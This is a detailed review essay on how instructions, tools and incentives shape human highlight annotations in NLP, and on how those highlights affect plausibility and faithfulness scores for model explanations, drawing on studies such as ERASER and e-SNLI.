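The click-only tool's higher agreement is not enough reason to prefer it, because what people agreed on also matters. Nearly everyone marks "worst", and people disagree mostly about how much context to include and how to treat indirect remarks. A tool that discourages them from marking context or indirect remarks will raise alpha by collecting less. Sullivan and colleagues recommend the click-only tool only to requesters who want consistent highlights and can accept that they carry less meaning.

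Group size also matters. When the researchers drew random sets of three participants instead of using all 18, the correlation between different instructions fell from above 0.9 to about 0.6. The correlation between groups of three with and without dragging was only slightly lower, at 0.51 to 0.53. In a dataset with three annotators per review, then, who the annotators are could affect which words are selected nearly as much as the tool does. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the low agreement casts doubt on treating human highlights as ground truth when scoring a model's explanations.

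A standard highlighting task also doesn't record evidence that the annotator noticed but discounted. In the second phase, some participants highlighted support for their chosen label and then for the label they had rejected. The median participant marked 10% to 13% of the words for the chosen label and another 3.5% to 4.8% for the rejected one. Participants agreed even less on which words supported the rejected label, with an alpha of 0.19 to 0.26.

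Under two of the three wordings in this phase, more than 70% of participants marked the same word as both positive and negative at least once. For example, one reviewer writes that a story was "not very interesting", and participants marked the whole phrase as negative and "interesting" as positive. These choices make sense when the phrases are read whole, but they would give contradictory evidence to a classifier that uses only single words. Zaidan and colleagues found something similar when two of them highlighted the same reviews. In a sentence beginning "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together", both marked some of the same text, one as a reason to call the review positive and the other as a reason to call it negative.

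### What highlights cost

Sullivan and colleagues found that labeling and highlighting a review took about 2.5 times as long as labeling alone, and highlighting for both labels took about 3.8 times as long. In an earlier study by Zaidan and colleagues, highlighting roughly doubled the time for three of the four annotators, but the fourth, a student, took 4.5 times as long. They explained that the increase was modest for the others because anyone who labels a review has to read it and notice some reasons anyway.

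Sullivan and colleagues conclude that highlights are worth collecting only if they help more than 2.5 times as much labeled data would. The 2007 results allow a rough check. With 800 training reviews, half of them highlighted, Zaidan and colleagues' classifier reached 89.2%. If labeling and highlighting a review takes 2.5 times as much work as labeling alone, those annotations took as much work as 1,400 plain labels (400 + 400 × 2.5). Plain labels on 1,600 reviews gave 88.5%, so the highlights gave slightly higher accuracy for less work, though the difference is less than two of the 200 test reviews. Highlighting the other 400 reviews would have added 600 labels' worth of work for another 0.1 points.

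A 2007 word-weighting classifier also had a lot left to learn. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, worked with a pretrained language model that already labeled short movie reviews with 94.2% accuracy. They used *explanation regularization*, which penalises the model during training when the words it relies on differ from the words people marked:

- total loss = labeling loss + λ × mismatch with the human highlights

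The number λ sets how much the mismatch counts. None of the 18 versions tested was significantly more accurate than the plain model on new reviews from the same collection, but several were on other collections. One version raised accuracy from 92.1% to 94.6% on restaurant reviews and from 89.8% to 95.5% on long film reviews, though the plain model's score on the long reviews varied widely between training runs.

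### Ten minutes of highlights or ten minutes of labels

Joshi and colleagues also compared ways to use an annotator's time. They had 178 Mechanical Turk workers annotate 200 short reviews, with three workers per review. Labeling a review took 141 seconds on average, highlighting with the label already given took 110, and doing both took 263. They then drew as much training data as annotators could produce in a given time at these speeds. All the models started with 1,000 labeled reviews, and extra time could go to labeling new reviews, highlighting some of the original 1,000, or labeling and highlighting new ones.

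The table gives results on a test in which people edited film reviews to change their meaning. A model gets credit for a review only if it classifies the original and all its edited versions correctly. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

| Extra annotation time | New labels | Highlights on the original reviews | New labels with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
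| 10 minutes | 68.2% | 73.8% | 65.0% |
| 5 hours | 71.6% | 72.4% | 74.5% |
| 24 hours | 71.6% | 73.4% | 70.7% |
| 48 hours | 77.1% | 73.4% | 78.7% |

Joshi and colleagues summarise their results as showing that highlighting makes better use of time than labeling, but their more detailed conclusion is that highlights do better only on small time budgets, while new labels, with or without highlights, do better on large ones. Even the advantage on small budgets is uncertain. Ten minutes is enough to highlight only five reviews, which is unlikely to have made much difference, and the starting score of 71.8% had a standard deviation of almost seven points between runs. On the largest budget, highlights were at a disadvantage because an annotator taking 110 seconds per review would run out of original reviews after about 31 hours.

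The recorded times look too long. Zaidan and colleagues' annotators labeled full-length reviews in an average of 28 to 104 seconds, while Joshi and colleagues' workers supposedly needed 141 seconds for a short one. The times also conflict with the reported pay. Joshi and colleagues paid 25 to 35 cents per review and report that everybody earned at least $16 an hour, but at the measured speeds workers would have earned between $5 and $10. Perhaps the clock kept running while workers took breaks or did other tasks. If so, the ratios between the three tasks may be more reliable than the times, but neither is reliable enough to budget from without a trial.

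### When highlights help

*Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reports that automatically generated highlights helped a review classifier just as much as human ones. Joshi and colleagues marked every word in the training reviews that appeared in two published lists of sentiment terms. On other review collections, this worked about as well as human highlights. On long film reviews, the model reached 95.8% with the lists and 95.5% with human highlights. The lists did worse on artificial tests of specific abilities, such as coping with changed names and places.

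This makes the loss of context in the click-only tool more serious. "Worst" and "bad" are words one would expect in a list of sentiment terms, which is available for free. A requester who pays people to click on them is buying the same information while discouraging judgments about phrases and indirect remarks, which a list can't supply.

Whether missing words do harm depends partly on the task. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, studied three datasets in which a model has to decide whether a text supports a statement or an answer. In MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions, their model was right 68% of the time when it read the whole passage and 74% when it read only the sentences people had highlighted. This advantage disappeared when they randomly removed about 40% of the highlighted words, whereas randomly adding the same number of irrelevant words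 lowered accuracy much less. On the other two datasets, e-SNLI and the fact-checking collection FEVER, the model needed more than 90% of the highlighted words to benefit.

Some highlights misled the model. In MultiRC, the model answered 26% of items wrongly from the highlighted text alone, and it would have answered 27% of those (about 7% of all items) correctly from the full passage. These highlights may have been good for human readers. In one FEVER example, the claim is that the film company Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The annotator's highlight left out the sentence naming its real owner, the Wanda Group. A better model picked out that sentence but still got the answer wrong.

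Training a model to reproduce the human highlights and answer from them lowered accuracy on MultiRC from 68.1% to 67.0%. Carton and colleagues got better results by penalising missed words more heavily than extra ones, selecting whole sentences, and tagging the important words while leaving the rest of the text visible. The best combination raised accuracy to 71.2% on MultiRC and from 90.2% to 91.5% on FEVER. The gain on e-SNLI was 0.4 points and not significant. These results were the best of 72 versions for MultiRC and FEVER and 36 for e-SNLI, so they probably overstate the gains slightly. Ignoring the misleading highlights during training either made no difference or reduced accuracy, possibly because it left less data to learn from.

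Carton and colleagues didn't test sentiment, and they point out that results may differ there because reviewers scatter their opinions throughout a text. Someone who misses one complaint in a hostile review will probably mark another. The effect of a missed phrase also depends on the training method. Explanation regularization treats every unmarked word as unimportant, so an annotator who skips a relevant phrase teaches the model to disregard it. In Zaidan and colleagues' method, an unmarked phrase is just a missing hint, which may be why they could tell annotators not to look too hard.

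## Same texts, different instructions: how wording changes explanation scores

In the movie-review study, rewording the request hardly changed what people highlighted. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee found a wording that did affect the highlights and measured how this changed the scores of explanation methods.

### Choosing the workers

Chiang and Lee used 100 sentences from SST-2, a set of short movie-review extracts labeled positive or negative, and 100 multiple-choice questions from CoS-E. They hand-picked items whose labels were correct and easy to predict. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw each text with its correct answer and marked each word 1 if it was important and 0 if it wasn't. Three workers annotated each item, each earning $0.08 per item, or $7.20 to $9.60 an hour at the expected 30 to 40 seconds per item. In the instructions, the requesters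 warned that they would reject any submission with no words marked as important.

Before varying the instructions, they varied the approval rate required of Mechanical Turk workers, which is the share of a worker's past submissions that requesters accepted. Among CoS-E submissions from workers with rates above 80%, about 17% had no words marked, despite the warning. With a cutoff of 95%, the figure was about 1.7%.

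A high approval rate didn't guarantee good work, however. At every approval level, some workers marked only the first word of a text or marked words apparently at random, as did some workers with the platform's "Master" qualification. Working time was a poor guide too. On SST-2, workers with approval rates above 80% averaged 71 seconds per item, while those above 95% averaged 30. Chiang and Lee eventually ran a ten-task trial and hand-picked workers who took a reasonable time and gave valid answers. Their results on wording therefore come from people who had already shown that they follow instructions.

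### Seven versions of the request

Four of the seven versions made nearly the same request, asking for the "words" or "parts" that support the answer or are critical for predicting it. A fifth asked, for each word, whether removing it would lower the worker's confidence in the answer. The last two also asked for supporting parts but added four worked examples, which marked either a few key words or long continuous spans.

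The table shows the average share of the text that workers marked.

| Instruction | SST-2 | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|
| Words that support the answer | 36% | 32% |
| Words critical for predicting it | 29% | 43% |
| Parts that support the answer | 32% | 30% |
| Parts critical for predicting it | 38% | 36% |
| Words whose removal lowers confidence | 21% | 20% |
| Supporting parts, with short examples | 36% | 33% |
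| Supporting parts, with long examples | 45% | 38% |

The removal question produced the shortest highlights on both datasets. It also discouraged people from marking common words such as "the" and "is", which made up 10% of the marked words on SST-2, versus 17% to 28% under the other instructions. Swapping near-synonyms had no consistent effect. Changing "support" to "critical" in the request for words shortened the highlights on SST-2 and lengthened them on CoS-E.

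Chiang and Lee conclude that examples can guide workers, because workers who saw long examples marked more text than those who saw short ones. But the short examples don't seem to have made workers mark less, since workers who saw them marked slightly more than workers who had the same wording and no examples.

Workers also didn't agree much when given examples. On SST-2, agreement by Cohen's kappa was highest among workers who answered the removal question and much lower under the other six instructions, including the two with examples. This may be because an example shows workers a finished highlight but leaves them to guess the rule behind it, while the removal question states the rule. Agreement between workers with different instructions was mostly poor. Removal highlights matched the others comparatively well, possibly because they contain only a few words that people mark under any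 instruction.

Most of these agreement patterns did not recur on CoS-E, where annotators generally agreed more. Chiang and Lee suggest this is because CoS-E's questions are shorter and people share common sense more than they share opinions about films. The removal question again produced short highlights.

### From highlights to a plausibility score

To measure plausibility, an evaluator uses the human highlight as an answer key. *ERASER* includes two ways of scoring the overlap. The first combines precision, the share of the model's words that are in the key, with recall, the share of the key's words that the model found:

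- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The second compares whole passages. It divides the number of words two passages share by the number that appear in at least one of them, and counts a match if the result is above 0.5.

Suppose a model explains a negative label by marking "a complete waste of time". If the annotator marked the same five words, F1 is 1.0. If the annotator marked only "waste", precision is 0.2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.33. The passage score gives the model no credit in the second case, because one shared word out of five is below the threshold.

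Chiang and Lee used a scoring procedure that removes much of this length effect. They tested five methods that rate how important each word is to a classifier, the language model BERT. For each sentence, they kept only as many top-rated words as the three annotators had marked on average, computed kappa with each annotator, and used the highest of the three values. If all three annotators had marked only "waste", a method would get a perfect score by rating "waste" highest. Score differences between instructions should then depend mostly on the order in which a method ranks the words.

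Two of the methods, Gradient and Integrated Gradients, swapped places in the ranking when the instructions changed. Gradient measures how much the classifier's score for the correct answer changes when a word's numerical representation changes slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up that response along a path from a blank input to the real one. The table gives their scores on SST-2, with the instructions ordered by how much text people marked.

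| Instruction | Share marked | Integrated Gradients | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words whose removal lowers confidence | 21% | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Words critical for predicting the answer | 29% | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Parts that support the answer | 32% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Words that support the answer | 36% | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Supporting parts, with short examples | 36% | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Parts critical for predicting the answer | 38% | 0.35 | 0.42 |
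| Supporting parts, with long examples | 45% | 0.34 | 0.41 |

A researcher who asked workers the removal question would conclude that Integrated Gradients gives more plausible explanations than Gradient, but one who showed them long examples would conclude the opposite. Gradient's score hardly changes as the highlights get longer, while Integrated Gradients' score falls almost steadily. Perhaps Integrated Gradients is good at finding the one or two strongest words but worse at choosing the next few, which only matter when the highlights are long.

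The figures come from 100 sentences and are reported without margins of error. The ranking flips between requests for supporting parts and requests for critical parts, which mean nearly the same thing, so some of the variation is probably noise. But under all seven instructions, Gradient, Integrated Gradients and a third gradient-based method scored higher than the other two methods, Occlusion and LIME, which work by hiding or deleting words.

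Occlusion hides a word and measures how far the score for the correct answer drops, which is almost exactly what the removal question asks people to imagine. Yet it scored only 0.34 against the removal highlights, and did equally well against the supporting parts. The comparison between methods and people looked quite different on CoS-E than on SST-2. Chiang and Lee think this may be because their classifier wasn't very accurate on CoS-E.

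### Why this wording mattered

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Sullivan and colleagues asked for words that were important or that suggested the label, and left people to decide what that meant. Four of the instructions in Chiang and Lee's study did the same, and they had no consistent effect either. The removal question instead defines importance by a test that workers can apply to each word. Someone who would otherwise mark all of "one of the best films of the year" is less likely to mark "of" after asking whether deleting it would change their mind.

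The interface probably helped, because rating each word makes workers consider all of them, while people who drag across a passage, as many could in the movie-review study, can skip over some. The SST-2 sentences were also only about 20 words long, compared with about 225 for the average review that Sullivan and colleagues used. Neither study tried the removal question on long texts, with a dragging tool, or with unselected workers, so how far its effect extends is unknown.

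The removal question might not work well on long texts. If a reviewer calls a film dull, slow and pointless, removing any one of those words leaves the other two, so a reader's confidence barely changes. A worker who took the question literally would therefore mark the fewest words in the passages with the most evidence.

### Sufficient keys for comprehensive models

People who justify a label usually stop once they have marked enough evidence to support it, whereas developers often build models that mark all the evidence. Developers do this because they test faithfulness by deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the model's confidence drops. If a model highlights only one "great" out of three, deleting it may not lower the model's confidence, even though the word contributed. The developers then measure plausibility by comparing the model's highlights with those of people who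 marked only some of the evidence. Wiegreffe and Marasović stress that a highlight doesn't have to be comprehensive to be valid; comprehensiveness is needed only to measure faithfulness.

Sun found that explanations made of linked phrases agreed with human annotations better than those made of single words, but did worse on the deletion test for comprehensiveness. A developer who picks a method by its agreement with people may therefore get one that leaves out more of what the model used.

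*ERASER* tried to fix the mismatch for movie reviews by collecting new, exhaustive highlights for testing. The new highlights covered 19.1% of the text in 50 reviews, compared with 7.5% for the original highlights in a set of 150. "Select ALL" had no such effect in the movie-review study, where only the instruction changed. *ERASER* also hired two fluent English speakers at $8.50 an hour and compared their work on six reviews with the researchers' own. Hourly pay and checking may have increased coverage as much as the instruction to be thorough.

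The training reviews kept their original highlights, which cover 9.4% of the text on average. Suppose a model learns to mark exactly that much, and every word it marks is in an answer key that covers 19.1% of the text. Its precision would be perfect, but its recall would be 0.49 and its F1 0.66, so it would lose a third of the available score by imitating the training annotators perfectly.

*ERASER* reports that one model scored an F1 of 0.285 on movie reviews when trained on human highlights and 0.322 when trained without them. The mismatch in length may partly explain the lower score. On the passage score, however, the model did better with highlights (0.124) than without them (0.012), so the choice of overlap measure alone can determine whether human highlights seem useful.

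The length of human highlights can also affect faithfulness scores. Many explanation methods score every word rather than selecting some, so an evaluator must decide how many of the top-scoring words to delete. *ERASER* defines one version of the test that sets this number to the average length of the human highlights in the dataset. If the instructions had led annotators to mark twice as much, the test would delete twice as many words.

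Accounting for such effects requires knowing what instructions the annotators read. Chiang and Lee reviewed the documentation for the seven datasets in *ERASER* and found that none of it was complete. For the three datasets with newly collected test highlights, they found the workers' qualifications and pay but no detailed instructions. For the other four, they found detailed instructions but neither qualifications nor pay.

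Researchers who rely on general descriptions of a dataset can misjudge what it contains. *ERASER* lists the highlights in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, as more or less comprehensive, but Carton, Rathore and Tan expected them not to be (*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, 2020). Both papers treated e-SNLI's highlights as comprehensive. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that these highlights can't be comprehensive, because the instructions for neutral pairs let workers mark words only in the hypothesis. They recommend publishing the instructions verbatim, or at least a screenshot of the interface.

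### Testing human highlights as if a model had made them

Carton and colleagues ran the deletion tests on human highlights from six datasets, with four kinds of classifier. The highlights often failed the tests, which they should pass if they are a gold standard. On the scale used here, 1 is the best score for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. For RoBERTa, the most accurate model, comprehensiveness was only 0.3 to 0.5, though that was better than for the simplest models. But in five of the six datasets, the highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for two much simpler models.

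A highlight can score poorly because of the annotator or because of the model. In one e-SNLI item, a man sits on a couch in the premise and is "laying" on it in the hypothesis. The annotator highlighted "sits" and "laying", which is a good reason for the label "contradiction". The highlight's sufficiency was only 0.002 because the model couldn't reach its answer from those two words.

The opposite happened with comments that contain no personal attack. One had no words highlighted at all and got a sufficiency of 0.97, since the model answers "no attack" when it sees an empty text. To correct for this, Carton and colleagues compare each highlight with an empty one:

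- normalised sufficiency = (score with the highlight − score with nothing) / (1 − score with nothing)

If the model scores 0.97 with no text and 0.98 with only the highlighted text, the normalised score is about 0.33, which more fairly measures what the highlight contributed.

They also deleted random words from the human highlights, a few at a time. In the three datasets for classifying single texts, including the movie reviews, the remaining words stayed sufficient through many deletions, while comprehensiveness fell quickly. This implies that the highlights contained several words that could each support the label. In the three datasets for comparing texts, sufficiency fell faster because the highlighted words depended more on one another.

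The difference might come from the tasks or from the instructions, and Carton and colleagues acknowledge that six datasets are too few to tell. Giving different instructions for the same texts, as Chiang and Lee did, is a better way to isolate the effect of wording.

### Highlights too short to help a reader

The removal question appeals to requesters because it yields compact highlights that people agree on. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) give a reason for caution in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* They built a model that highlights any chosen share of a text and used it on 100 movie reviews that it had classified correctly. Mechanical Turk workers saw only the highlighted words, with dots replacing the rest, and guessed whether each review was positive or negative. Other workers saw random words covering the same share of the text.

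When shown 10% of the text, workers were right 61% of the time with the model's highlights and 63% of the time with random words. Longer highlights did better than random words, and the gains from added length began to level off at around 40% of the text. Shen and colleagues note that most earlier models marked 10% to 30% of these reviews.

Overlap with human highlights is a poor guide to whether an explanation helps. At the 50% setting, the model found half of the words in the human highlights, as a random half of the review would be expected to, yet readers did better with the model's half than with a random one. The model's F1 was still higher than those of three competing models, 0.34 against 0.23 to 0.28. Short human highlights may still be useful, since a person who could mark only a tenth of a review might well choose more helpful words than the model did.

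### Language models that highlight their own reasons

Developers can now ask a language model which words led to its answer. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compares these self-explanations with human highlights. Its current version covers four small open models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3. On English movie-review sentences from SST, agreement between models and people, measured by kappa, was mostly 0.4 to 0.6. On long news articles about forced labour, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.48, depending on the type of abuse. On claims about climate change, it was 0.12 to 0.24, but the three human annotators averaged only 0.36 with one another on this task.

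The SST sentences came with highlights from two studies that gave annotators different instructions. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023), crowdworkers chose a label and then marked the "supporting evidence" for it. In the other study, two annotators with linguistic training marked support for a label they were given. Brandl and Eberle found moderate agreement with both sets, but the sentences and annotators also differed, so this is weak evidence about whether the instructions mattered.

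The models had different instructions again. For SST, the prompt asked for individual words and set a maximum number, whereas people had marked parts of the sentence. Some of the disagreement between models and people may therefore come from the difference in instructions. Brandl and Eberle acknowledge that the guidelines and their level of detail varied between the human studies. They also found that masking the words a model had named affected its answer at least as much as masking the words people had marked, particularly for the first tenth of the text. Evidently, a self-explanation that scores badly for plausibility can still identify words the model depends on.

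Researchers can mistake a difference in instructions for a difference of opinion. In *LiTEx* (2025), two annotators highlighted words in 201 e-SNLI items. Their highlights had an overlap of 0.89 with each other (shared words divided by all the words either marked), but 0.66 and 0.71 with the original e-SNLI highlights. The paper attributes the lower figures to subjectivity. But the new annotators marked the words that supported a written explanation they were shown, while e-SNLI's workers marked words before writing their own explanation. The close agreement between two people with the same instructions suggests that the change of task explains at least part of the gap.

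Instructions can also change the kind of reason people give in their own words. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compares ordinary written rationales with those from a version of the task meant to draw on annotators' lived experience. The share of rationales that appealed to the annotator's own position, such as a personal episode or group membership, rose from 20.8% to 50.8%. Appeals to the literal wording alone fell from 40.8% to 12.5%, and the share that acknowledged more than one reading stayed at 16.7%. The rise in appeals to the annotator's position is only just significant when the analysis treats each participant as one observation (p = 0.041), so its size is uncertain.

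Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that scoring a self-explanation against a single human explanation penalises valid alternatives, and that evaluators should accept several. This would help with differences between annotators but do less to correct for the wording of the instructions, because ten annotators who all answered the removal question would tend to leave out the same supporting phrases.

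Human conventions about highlighting also reach models through synthetic data. *Learning to Explain* (2026) hand-labeled 30 SST-2 sentences to establish what a useful highlight looks like, then used them to refine the prompt for a language model that annotated about 6,000 training sentences. Any habit in the 30 examples, such as marking only "waste" in "a complete waste of time", could recur throughout the training data.

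## e-SNLI: explanations written under form checks

For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had Mechanical Turk workers explain the labels of SNLI's roughly 570,000 sentence pairs. The researchers used software to check the form of the explanations, but software can't easily measure how good an explanation is.

The 6,325 workers wrote an average of 86 explanations each. Wiegreffe and Marasović give this figure as 860, which would make more than five million explanations, but Hugging Face's dataset card for e-SNLI lists 549,367 training pairs, or about 87 per worker. Output was very uneven, with a standard deviation of 403. These figures imply that, averaging over explanations instead of workers, each explanation came from someone who wrote nearly 2,000 on average. Camburu and colleagues don't report what they paid.

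### What the browser checked

Each worker saw the two sentences and the gold label, then highlighted the words that seemed essential to it. According to the README file for *e-SNLI*, they had to click every word individually, which in the movie-review study led people to leave out context. The rules depended on the label:

- entailment: at least one word in the premise, with words in the hypothesis optional
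- contradiction: at least one word in each sentence
- neutral: at least one word in the hypothesis and none in the premise

The worker then wrote an explanation. The browser blocked it if it had fewer than three tokens, copied either sentence, used fewer than half of the highlighted words, or contained only highlighted words.

Given the premise "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck", which entails "A man is touching a truck", a worker wrote "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." The three-token minimum stops workers from typing only "obvious", and the rule against copying stops them from pasting in one of the sentences. Requiring highlighted words keeps the explanation on topic, and requiring other words too should make the worker connect them. Camburu and colleagues required only half of the highlighted words because insisting on exact spellings might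 have produced ungrammatical sentences.

This is an acceptable reason, but it also shows the easiest way to pass the checks, which is to take a phrase from each sentence and put "implies" between them. The browser couldn't check whether the first phrase implied the second.

Workers could also get around the copying rule by pasting in a whole sentence and adding a few words. *NILE* (2020), which trained models on the dataset, dropped training examples whose explanations contained the entire premise or hypothesis. This left about 532,000 examples, so roughly 3% of the explanations had passed the check despite containing a full copy. Some of these may be fair explanations of very short sentences.

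### Highlights that can't justify "neutral"

Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), explains why workers were barred from highlighting words in the premise of neutral pairs. Workers tended to point out details of the premise that were missing from the hypothesis, when they should have done the reverse. The rule made them look for what the hypothesis added.

The resulting highlights are often poor evidence for the label. In an example from Wiegreffe and Marasović, the premise is "A shirtless man wearing white shorts", and in the hypothesis he is running on the sidewalk. The highlight includes "running on the sidewalk", but without the premise a reader can't tell that this is new information, and the same words could belong to an entailment or a contradiction. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that for neutral pairs the highlights were only a step towards the written explanation,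 and they advise researchers not to evaluate models against highlights with low sufficiency.

Under these rules, the position of the highlights can also reveal the label. Annotators must highlight at least one word in the premise for entailment and contradiction pairs, and can't highlight any there for neutral pairs. A model given only the highlighted words could therefore identify every neutral pair from the lack of premise words, without using the meaning of any word.

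This complicates a result from Carton and colleagues. Their RoBERTa model, trained on full sentences, was significantly less accurate on e-SNLI when it saw only the highlighted words. Training it on the highlighted words alone improved its accuracy significantly. They considered such improvements a hopeful sign for teaching models with human highlights, but on e-SNLI some of the gain may come from the blank premises. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) still uses these highlights when it compares how sufficient highlights are with how well models learn from them.

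### Errors that passed the checks

Many explanations that passed the form checks only restated the premise and hypothesis, as in "Just because [entire premise] doesn't mean [entire hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues listed 56 templates of this kind and searched the dataset for explanations within ten character edits of one. They had these explanations rewritten, which made up 11% of the total.

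e-SNLI also reports an error rate of 9.62% in 1,000 explanations graded by hand. The rate was 7.26% for neutral pairs, 9.38% for contradictions and 19.55% for entailments. The paper attributes the high rate for entailments partly to incentives, since workers had a reason to write less and often gave only one argument where the pair needed several. This is plausible, but the study didn't vary the pay or the required length, so how many of the errors incentives explain is unknown.

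The grading standard must explain some of the difference. One good reason was enough for full marks on a neutral or contradictory pair, but an explanation of an entailment had to cover every part of the hypothesis that wasn't in the premise. For example, a model's explanation that "three young men are people" scored 0.33 on the hypothesis that three people wearing hoods pose for a picture, because it gave one of three reasons. A worker who always gave exactly one good reason would therefore lose marks only on entailments.

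The other cause Camburu and colleagues give is that many entailed hypotheses nearly repeat part of the premise, like the one about the men at the festival, and workers often just restated the hypothesis. According to the thesis, this isn't strictly an error, since there was nothing salient to explain, but the graders counted it as one.

### Reading the label from the explanation

Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the label from the explanation alone, and it was right 96.83% of the time. This could mean that the explanations are informative, because a complete argument for "contradiction" should lead a reader to "contradiction". It could also mean that workers used different stock phrases for different labels, so that a classifier can label "Just because X doesn't mean Y" as neutral whatever X and Y are.

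An explanation can give a good reason without revealing the label. "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". For the contradiction, a worker could instead write that there "cannot be no person in the park" if a woman is there, which does reveal the label. The thesis reports that label-revealing explanations dominate the dataset. The instructions encouraged them by asking for explanations that made sense without the sentence pair, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women" instead of "It cannot be inferred they are women".

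The error rates suggest that the classifier predicts labels partly from how the explanations are phrased. Graders rejected about 8% of the explanations for neutral and contradictory pairs, but the classifier missed only about 3% of labels overall, so some explanations probably reveal the label without justifying it. The paper includes no test of how many do, such as deleting the connecting words and retraining the classifier.

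Such leakage causes trouble for evaluators who judge an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict a model's answer. An explanation that simply gives away the answer will do very well. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimates that human explanations leak the label about 97% of the time in e-SNLI, though it doesn't regard leakage as a sign of a bad explanation. Its remedy is to calculate the benefit separately for explanations that leak and those that don't:

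- benefit = (share of answers predicted with the explanation) − (share predicted without it)
- adjusted score = (benefit for leaking explanations + benefit for the others) / 2

If 970 of 1,000 explanations leak, the other 30 determine half the score, so a few unusual items can change it a lot. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) likewise warns that heavy leakage may cancel the benefit of the adjustment.

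### Explaining a pair from the hypothesis alone

SNLI's hypotheses contain clues to their labels, so Camburu and colleagues tested whether a model could also use those clues to write explanations. A network given only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right. A network with the same kind of encoder, trained to write explanations instead, scored 6.83 out of 100, with partial marks. The researchers conclude that producing correct explanations from such clues is about ten times harder than producing correct labels.

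The direction of this result is convincing, but the factor of ten isn't very meaningful. Guessing gets a third of the labels right and practically none of the explanations. The networks also wrote poor explanations when they had both sentences. One that predicted a label and then explained it got 80 of 100 labels right, and its explanations for those 80 were 34.68% correct, which is equivalent to about 28 correct explanations per 100 pairs. It is therefore fairer to compare the hypothesis-only score with 28 than with 100.

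Learning to explain barely changed that network's accuracy on the full test set, which was 83.96% with explanations and 84.01% without them. A network that wrote the explanation first and chose the label from it was slightly less accurate (81.71%), but 64.27% of its explanations were correct when the label was right. The first network's ability to explain didn't carry over to the other kinds of text in MultiNLI, where only 1.92% of its explanations for correctly labeled pairs were correct and most of its explanations were nonsense or off topic.

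### Are templates a defect?

Rewriting 11% of the explanations didn't get rid of templates. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) listed 28 templates that cover most of what remained. Many use the same wording as the ones the e-SNLI team had filtered out.

| Label | Filtered out | Still common |
|---|---|---|
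| Entailment | [premise] implies [hypothesis] | X implies Y |
| Neutral | Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis] | Just because X doesn't mean Y |
| Contradiction | It can either be [premise] or [hypothesis] | either X or Y |

If workers fill the neutral template with whole sentences, it is true of every neutral pair and adds nothing to the label. According to the thesis, a program could generate such explanations. To fill the template with short phrases, a worker must at least find the part of the pair that matters.

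Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues call the remaining templates "a natural consequence of the task" and of SNLI, and stress that the instructions didn't require them. Wiegreffe and Marasović agree that not all template-like explanations are uninformative. They advise requesters to run a pilot study to see how people explain a task, and to build any regular structure they find into the form. They also want requesters to document the templates, because these can affect models trained on the data.

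A regular form is not a defect in itself. "A dog is an animal" follows a template and is the best possible explanation for some pairs. It is less certain that the task alone produces so many templates. The e-SNLI workers knew the label, had to reuse words from the pair and had to add something to connect them, all of which favours "X implies Y". To test whether the task alone is responsible, a requester would have to collect explanations of the same pairs without the checks.

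The later *e-SNLI-VE* (2020), which replaces SNLI's captions with the original photos, used a different procedure. New workers chose the label themselves before highlighting and explaining, and the requesters hid an item with a known label among every ten. But the collection kept the most relevant rule, that workers had to build their explanations from words they had highlighted.

Models trained on e-SNLI reproduce the templates. One of the first team's networks wrongly labeled the pair about the people in hoods as neutral. Its explanation, which began with "Just because", was that being in the middle of a street "doesn't mean they are posing for a picture". Wiegreffe and Marasović cite another study in which models trained on these explanations generated template-like text for a related task.

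Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues examined the network that writes an explanation before predicting a label, and found that 97.4% of its explanations for SNLI's test set contained a negation or matched one of the 28 templates. That figure overstates how uniform the explanations are, because one of the templates is as general as "X is Y".

They used the templates to search for contradictions among the network's explanations. They altered an explanation by removing a "not" or moving its key phrases into another label's template, then had a second network write a hypothesis that might prompt the altered version. Given a premise about a man snowboarding in midair, the network labeled one hypothesis an entailment and explained, "Snowboarding is done outside." When the hypothesis became "The guy is outside", it answered "contradiction" and wrote, "Snowboarding is not done outside."

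The search found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations from 9,824 test items, and the researchers estimate that about 443 of these pairs came from realistic hypotheses. The network seems to have learned which sentence forms go with which labels better than the facts that go into them. However, the researchers found no contradictions when they read samples of its explanations by hand, so the problem wasn't frequent in ordinary use. The network dates from 2018, and a current language model would presumably state correctly that people snowboard outdoors.

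### Three explanations for the same pair

Each training pair has one explanation, but each of the roughly 20,000 validation and test pairs has three, which are sometimes nearly identical. *e-SNLI to DeepA2*, a guide to converting the dataset, reproduces an item whose premise describes a church choir and whose hypothesis is that the church has cracks in the ceiling. Two of the three explanations are "Not all churches have cracks in the ceiling."

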